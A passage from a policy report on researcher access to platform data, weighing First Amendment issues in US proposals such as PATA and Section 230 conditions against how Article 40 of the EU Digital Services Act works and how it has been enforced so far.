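The answer could also differ by project, because the NSF would decide which data each team needs. In a study of self-harm content, the number of times teenagers saw a post would be a fact, while the company's internal label for it, such as "promotes self-harm," would be a judgment about its meaning. A request for labels marking political posts as misinformation would come close to what the appeals court rejected in California.

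The safe harbor avoids most of these problems because it doesn't make a platform disclose anything. The public's interest in understanding platforms supports both the safe harbor and a disclosure mandate, but only the safe harbor can also be defended on the ground that it compels no speech. In her testimony, Farid Johnson said that conditions such as researcher access could respect the First Amendment and even promote its values, but she did not explain how Congress should draft a mandate that does so.

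### Would a condition on Section 230 help?

Making Section 230 immunity conditional seems to let platforms choose between sharing data and losing the immunity. Congress might appear free to set this condition because it created the immunity and could repeal it.

The doctrine of unconstitutional conditions limits that freedom. The government generally may not use a benefit to make people give up a constitutional right, even if it didn't have to offer the benefit. In *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), for example, the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that gave veterans a tax exemption only if they declared that they didn't advocate overthrowing the government. California couldn't use the exemption to control speech, even though it had no duty to offer one.

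Making data sharing a condition of Section 230 immunity would raise little extra difficulty if Congress could validly require it directly, but would face a serious challenge if a direct requirement would violate the First Amendment. Defenders of the condition could argue that it is closely related to the benefit, since the immunity helped platforms grow and the data would show how they use their reach. This argument is reasonable, but it would not justify every condition Congress might choose. A condition barring platforms from suing good-faith researchers would be much safer, because it would not compel disclosure.

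Farid Johnson's own defense of Section 230 also implies that a platform that lost its immunity for refusing to share data would start deleting truthful accusations for fear of defamation suits. Users would then bear part of the punishment for the company's refusal. Fining platforms that breach a direct duty to share data would avoid this, which is a stronger reason for her preferred approach than the one she gave.

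### Two features a free-speech group might question

PATA's prepublication review by the FTC and its bar on judicial review of project approvals both raise free-speech concerns.

Even a review limited to personal information and trade secrets would give a government agency some control over speech before it reaches the public, and courts are especially suspicious of such powers. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a prompt decision and quick access to judicial review. The 2023 bill does not guarantee researchers either of these protections.

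The government could reasonably reply that researchers would receive the data only because the law gave it to them. In *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984), the Court let a judge stop a newspaper from publishing information it had obtained only through a lawsuit's disclosure process. That would help justify checks for personal information more than checks for trade secrets, which could block a study's main finding. A short deadline for the checks and a right to appeal to a court would answer much of the objection.

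The bar on judicial review would apply even if a research team suspected that the NSF had rejected its project for political reasons, or a platform thought an approved project intruded on its editorial judgment. *Moody* makes the bar more serious because the Court discouraged challenges to whole laws and focused on particular applications, which under PATA would be individual projects. Courts are reluctant to read such a bar as excluding constitutional claims, so a platform could probably still raise the First Amendment as a defense if sued for refusing to comply. A rejected researcher would have no enforcement case in which to raise a constitutional claim.

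Farid Johnson mentioned neither feature in her testimony, and no statement by the Institute on either has been found. Its silence on the FTC's review is surprising because in 2019 the Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union sued over the system that requires former intelligence employees to submit their writing for government approval. They objected to its vague standards and lack of firm deadlines. The courts rejected that challenge, but the complaint about deadlines applies equally to PATA's 2023 text.

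## What does Article 40 of the Digital Services Act give researchers, and is it working?

The European Union adopted the Digital Services Act (DSA) in 2022. Article 40 requires very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to share data with researchers. The European Commission decides which services qualify. They include Facebook, TikTok and X, as well as Google's services, online shops such as Temu, and porn sites. A company that breaks the Act risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, as Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act*, a guide to the law.

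### Public and non-public data

Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can see on the service, such as public posts. Researchers apply to the company, which might give them an API or a searchable library. The article expressly includes researchers who work at nonprofits rather than universities. All applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to protect the data. The Irish regulator can't request this kind of data for them from companies based in Ireland, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*.

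Article 40(4) covers data that outsiders can't see. To get it, a researcher applies to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator. If the coordinator approves the researcher and the project, it requires the company to provide the data.

Researchers can use either route only to study "systemic risks" in the EU, which the Act defines broadly to include illegal content, threats to elections, and serious harm to minors or to people's mental well-being. Article 40(4) also lets them test whether a company's measures against these risks work. The self-harm study would qualify if it looked at risks to teenagers in Europe, and it would need the second route.

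### The self-harm study under Article 40(4)

The European Commission announced the detailed procedure in a delegated act on July 2, 2025, and the act took effect on October 29. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) requires every applicant to belong to a research organization, such as a university, so a newspaper reporter would not qualify. Applicants must also disclose the project's funding, declare that they have no relevant commercial interests and promise to publish their results free of charge.

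Researchers based in the United States can apply. Van de Kerkhof (2025) notes in *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access* that the rules put no geographical limit on research organizations. *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* also concludes that researchers can be based anywhere, provided they study risks in the EU. PATA, by contrast, would admit only US institutions. An American team using Article 40 would still need a lawful way to transfer Europeans' personal data to the United States, and the delegated act mentions such transfers as a possible reason for delay.

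Suppose the team wants data from Instagram, whose owner, Meta, has its European headquarters in Ireland. A team at a French university could apply to the French coordinator, which would make an initial assessment and send it with the application to the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. A team at an American university would apply directly to Coimisiún na Meán because the US has no coordinator. The Irish regulator makes the final decision in both cases.

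The application must describe the data and explain why the study needs it, what the risks are and how the team would protect users. Companies have to publish catalogues of the data they hold, but the team may ask for items that aren't listed. The delegated act's preamble gives examples of data researchers can request, including records of what individual users saw, the data behind personalized recommendations and the results of tests that companies run on new features. These examples are close to what the self-harm study would need.

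If Meta contested the request at every opportunity, the case would go through these steps:

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to request the data | Coordinator | 80 working days, which it can extend |
| Ask for changes to the request | Platform | 15 days |
| Decide on those changes | Coordinator | 15 days |
| Ask for mediation | Platform | 5 working days |
| Agree on a mediator and begin | Coordinator and platform | 20 working days |
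| Mediate | Coordinator and platform | At most 40 working days |
| Give access | Platform | The date set in the request |
| Confirm that access has begun | Platform | 3 working days |

If the coordinator approves the application, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" specifying the data, the method of access and the start and end dates of access. If it doesn't approve the application, it must tell the lead researcher why. The coordinator can take longer than 80 working days in justified cases, and the delegated act sets no maximum for the extension.

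A platform can seek changes to a data request by arguing that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing it would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets. The coordinator then considers how likely and how severe the harm would be, and whether the planned safeguards would prevent it. Commercial interests may justify tighter safeguards, but they don't automatically justify a refusal. For instance, Meta might persuade the coordinator to keep Instagram's ranking scores in a secure workspace, but it couldn't withhold them merely because they were valuable.

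**Mediation.** A platform that loses can ask for mediation at its own expense. The coordinator may decline to take part, and the coordinator's decision stands if mediation fails. Either side can go to court at any stage, whereas PATA would bar judicial review of project approvals.

The platform may have to send the data to the research team or let the team work with it in a secure environment run by the platform or a third party. It must also supply the documentation needed to understand the data, and it can't restrict the team's standard analytical tools unless the request says so. The delegated act does not provide for an agency to check findings before publication, whereas PATA would have the FTC do so. But the conditions of access could include a nondisclosure agreement, so a dispute over trade secrets might still affect what the team could publish.

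Van de Kerkhof calculates that the process could last up to 150 working days, not counting the time allowed for requesting and arranging mediation. With that time included, a fully contested case would take about eight months, or longer if the coordinator extended its deadline. A researcher on a one-year contract could easily run out of funding before the data arrived.

### No approvals yet

By May 19, 2026, coordinators had received 49 applications, mostly for social media data, and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the law firm Matheson wrote that Ireland had not yet issued its first reasoned request.

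Coordinators had still not approved a single application by September 16, according to notes by Bruns (2026) in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* on a conference talk in Hamburg by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute. By then, the ordinary limit of 80 working days had passed for all 49 applications counted in May. The coordinators had presumably extended their deadlines, rejected some applications or treated others as incomplete. Weller said they went through several rounds of questions with researchers before considering approval.

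There is no known approval or delivery of non-public data since then, so more than a year after the delegated act took effect, no known study shows what Article 40(4) can produce. Some of the delay is understandable in a new system that handles sensitive data, and Ireland has a disproportionate share of the work because so many large platforms are based there. But when regulators miss deadlines, applicants can't rely on those deadlines to plan their studies.

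### Public data and the case against X

Article 40(12) has produced more visible results, largely because the Commission has enforced it. On December 5, 2025, it fined X €120 million for breaking the DSA. Of that, €40 million was for failures on researcher access, according to Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*. X had defined eligible researchers too narrowly, handled applications badly, and limited how much data researchers could have and for how long.

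According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, the Commission also concluded in its decision that platforms can't use their contracts to forbid qualifying researchers to scrape public data, and can't turn researchers away because of their affiliation or location. An access mandate thus gave researchers part of what the Knight First Amendment Institute wants from a safe harbor. The protection is narrower than the Institute's proposal, though, since Article 40 wouldn't help a journalist investigating X's effect on an American election.

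X has since agreed, in an action plan, to screen applications faster, provide public data free of charge and stop prohibiting eligible researchers from scraping it. The board of national coordinators called the overall plan insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in how X proposed to audit the changes. The Commission clarified some points and still accepted the plan on July 16, 2026, as it announced in *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X has six months, until January 2027, to carry it out.

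The gains may also be temporary, because the legal questions behind the decision are before an EU court. *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers*, published by Tech Policy Press, warns that the court could narrow every platform's duties if X wins. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, to which the Knight First Amendment Institute belongs, has asked to intervene in the case.

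The cases against Meta and TikTok are less advanced. On October 24, 2025, the Commission announced its preliminary view that both had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). It suspected that their complicated procedures and tools often left researchers with partial or unreliable data, according to European Interest's news report *Commission*. Meta denied breaking the law. It said it had changed its data access tools since the DSA took effect and was confident that they complied.

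On November 30, 2026, the Commission accepted binding commitments from Meta on how users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions. The announcement, *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, does not mention researcher access, so that part of the case appears to be still open. AliExpress, the Chinese shopping site, has also given the Commission commitments in a case that involved public data for research.

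### What ChatGPT's designation adds

In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and Reddit and Roblox as very large platforms. They have until the end of December to comply with the stricter duties, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. Researchers will then be able to use Article 40 to seek data from all three.

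Article 40(12) could restore some of the access to Reddit that researchers lost when the company withdrew its earlier tools. It will probably matter less for ChatGPT, because most activity there is private conversation. To study how ChatGPT responds to European teenagers who mention self-harm, researchers would need to use Article 40(4) and persuade a coordinator that records of those conversations are necessary and that they can protect them.

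The DSA has no category for AI chatbots, and Weller noted that the Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine because it can search the web. OpenAI might argue that this designation doesn't cover conversations in which ChatGPT doesn't search the web.

### Security, secrecy and the meaning of "data"

Platforms fought the access rules while the Commission was drafting them. According to Weller, they argued that their data was highly sensitive and that researchers would handle it carelessly, although the platforms themselves regularly sold data to customers. The comparison with data sales is fair for public posts, but weaker for a record of every self-harm video a 14-year-old watched.

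Van de Kerkhof supports access but has a privacy concern too: universities in some countries are under political pressure, and a government might exploit data that researchers had obtained from Europe. An earlier draft of the delegated act required coordinators to consult privacy regulators, but the final version only allows it. The delegated act also has no equivalent of PATA's ban on government demands for researchers' data. An American university might best protect the data by leaving it in a secure environment in Europe.

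TikTok argued that loosening its safeguards for researchers could bring the DSA into conflict with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. The delegated act largely resolves this concern for non-public data. Its preamble says that Article 40(4) legally obliges platforms to share the personal data specified in a reasoned request, which gives them a lawful basis under the GDPR for doing so. But TikTok's dispute with the Commission concerns public data, which the delegated act doesn't regulate.

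On September 17, 2026, the European Data Protection Board, made up of the EU's privacy regulators, adopted *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026). The guidelines recommend that platforms not permanently store a user's age or age range from age checks if their only reason is the DSA's duty to protect minors. This is sensible for privacy, but it could leave the team behind the self-harm study relying on the ages that teenagers gave when they signed up, which are often false.

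The delegated act left significant barriers in place for researchers, according to *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025), written by participants in an 18-month pilot supported by the European Research Council. One barrier is that applicants must describe data they have never seen. Van de Kerkhof compares the data catalogue to a restaurant menu that leaves out some dishes. If a platform replies that it doesn't hold the data, neither the researchers nor the coordinator can easily check. Weller called the catalogues published so far superficial.

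The companies' annual reports on systemic risks offer some clues about what data researchers could request. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a public, searchable library of these reports. If Instagram's report mentioned an internal measure of teenagers' exposure to self-harm content, the team could ask for it by name.

The meaning of "data" is disputed because neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines it. Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that platforms have taken it to mean predefined, anonymized sets of aggregate numbers. Such figures might show how many teenagers saw self-harm posts, but not how one teenager's feed changed over several weeks. That reading is hard to reconcile with the delegated act, whose examples of data include individual users' exposure and engagement histories. Platforms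 have a better case for excluding internal policy documents and what they infer about users, such as a guess that someone is depressed. Van de Kerkhof considers it unclear whether researchers can request either.

### Pressure from Washington

The decision against X also became part of an American political campaign against the DSA. On January 28, 2026, Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee published the decision's text and called it a "secret censorship decision," according to Marsh and Seiling (2026) in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*. The label is misleading for the part on researcher access, which orders X to let people study public posts, not to remove them.

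Goldman's warning about censorship by transparency is a more serious objection. According to the delegated act's preamble, researchers' findings "can constitute valuable input for the enforcement" of the DSA, so a study could prompt the Commission to investigate how a platform treats lawful but harmful posts.

The US government also acted against individuals on December 23, 2025, when the State Department announced visa restrictions on five Europeans whom it accused of pressing American platforms to censor opinions. They included Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the DSA, and Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the nonprofit that X had sued. A foreign researcher at an American university might now hesitate to ask a European regulator for a US company's data, even though the restrictions did not target people for applying under Article 40.

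### Farid Johnson and *Better Access*

No statement by Farid Johnson or the Knight First Amendment Institute about the delegated act has been found, including in the consultation on the draft. The separate Knight-Georgetown Institute did comment, writing that the draft's standards could be "transformative." In *Feedback on the EU's Digital Services Act*, New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics thanked the Commission for mandating access.

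The closest Farid Johnson has come to a published view on Article 40 is *Better Access*, the Knight-Georgetown Institute's report of November 2025. Its expert group had 20 members, including her colleague Alex Abdo and Laura Edelson of Ad Observer. The report welcomes rules such as Article 40 that are beginning to require access to public data, but describes them as limited and at an early stage.

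*Better Access* proposes a minimum that every platform should provide, focused on the most influential public data. This includes posts that spread exceptionally widely, the accounts of governments, politicians and other prominent people, and business accounts and advertising. The group kept the range narrow partly to protect privacy, since a family photo shared with a few followers shouldn't be treated like a head of state's announcement.

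What counts as influential would depend on the place and the language. A post that reached 9,000 people could matter a great deal in a small country, yet it would fall below PATA's minimum of 10,000 viewers. *Better Access* therefore allows for both relative and absolute thresholds.

The report asks platforms to maintain a regularly updated data source such as an API, answer requests for tailored datasets, and let researchers collect public data independently, usually by scraping, so that they can check what the platforms supply.

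These proposals are closer to Article 40(12) than to Article 40(4). They would help the self-harm team find widely shared posts, but not learn which teenagers had seen them. The group describes its framework as a minimum and recognizes that research with non-public data is also important. The group made its recommendations collectively, so they don't show whether Farid Johnson supports each one, or whether she thinks the United States should copy Europe's system of vetted access.
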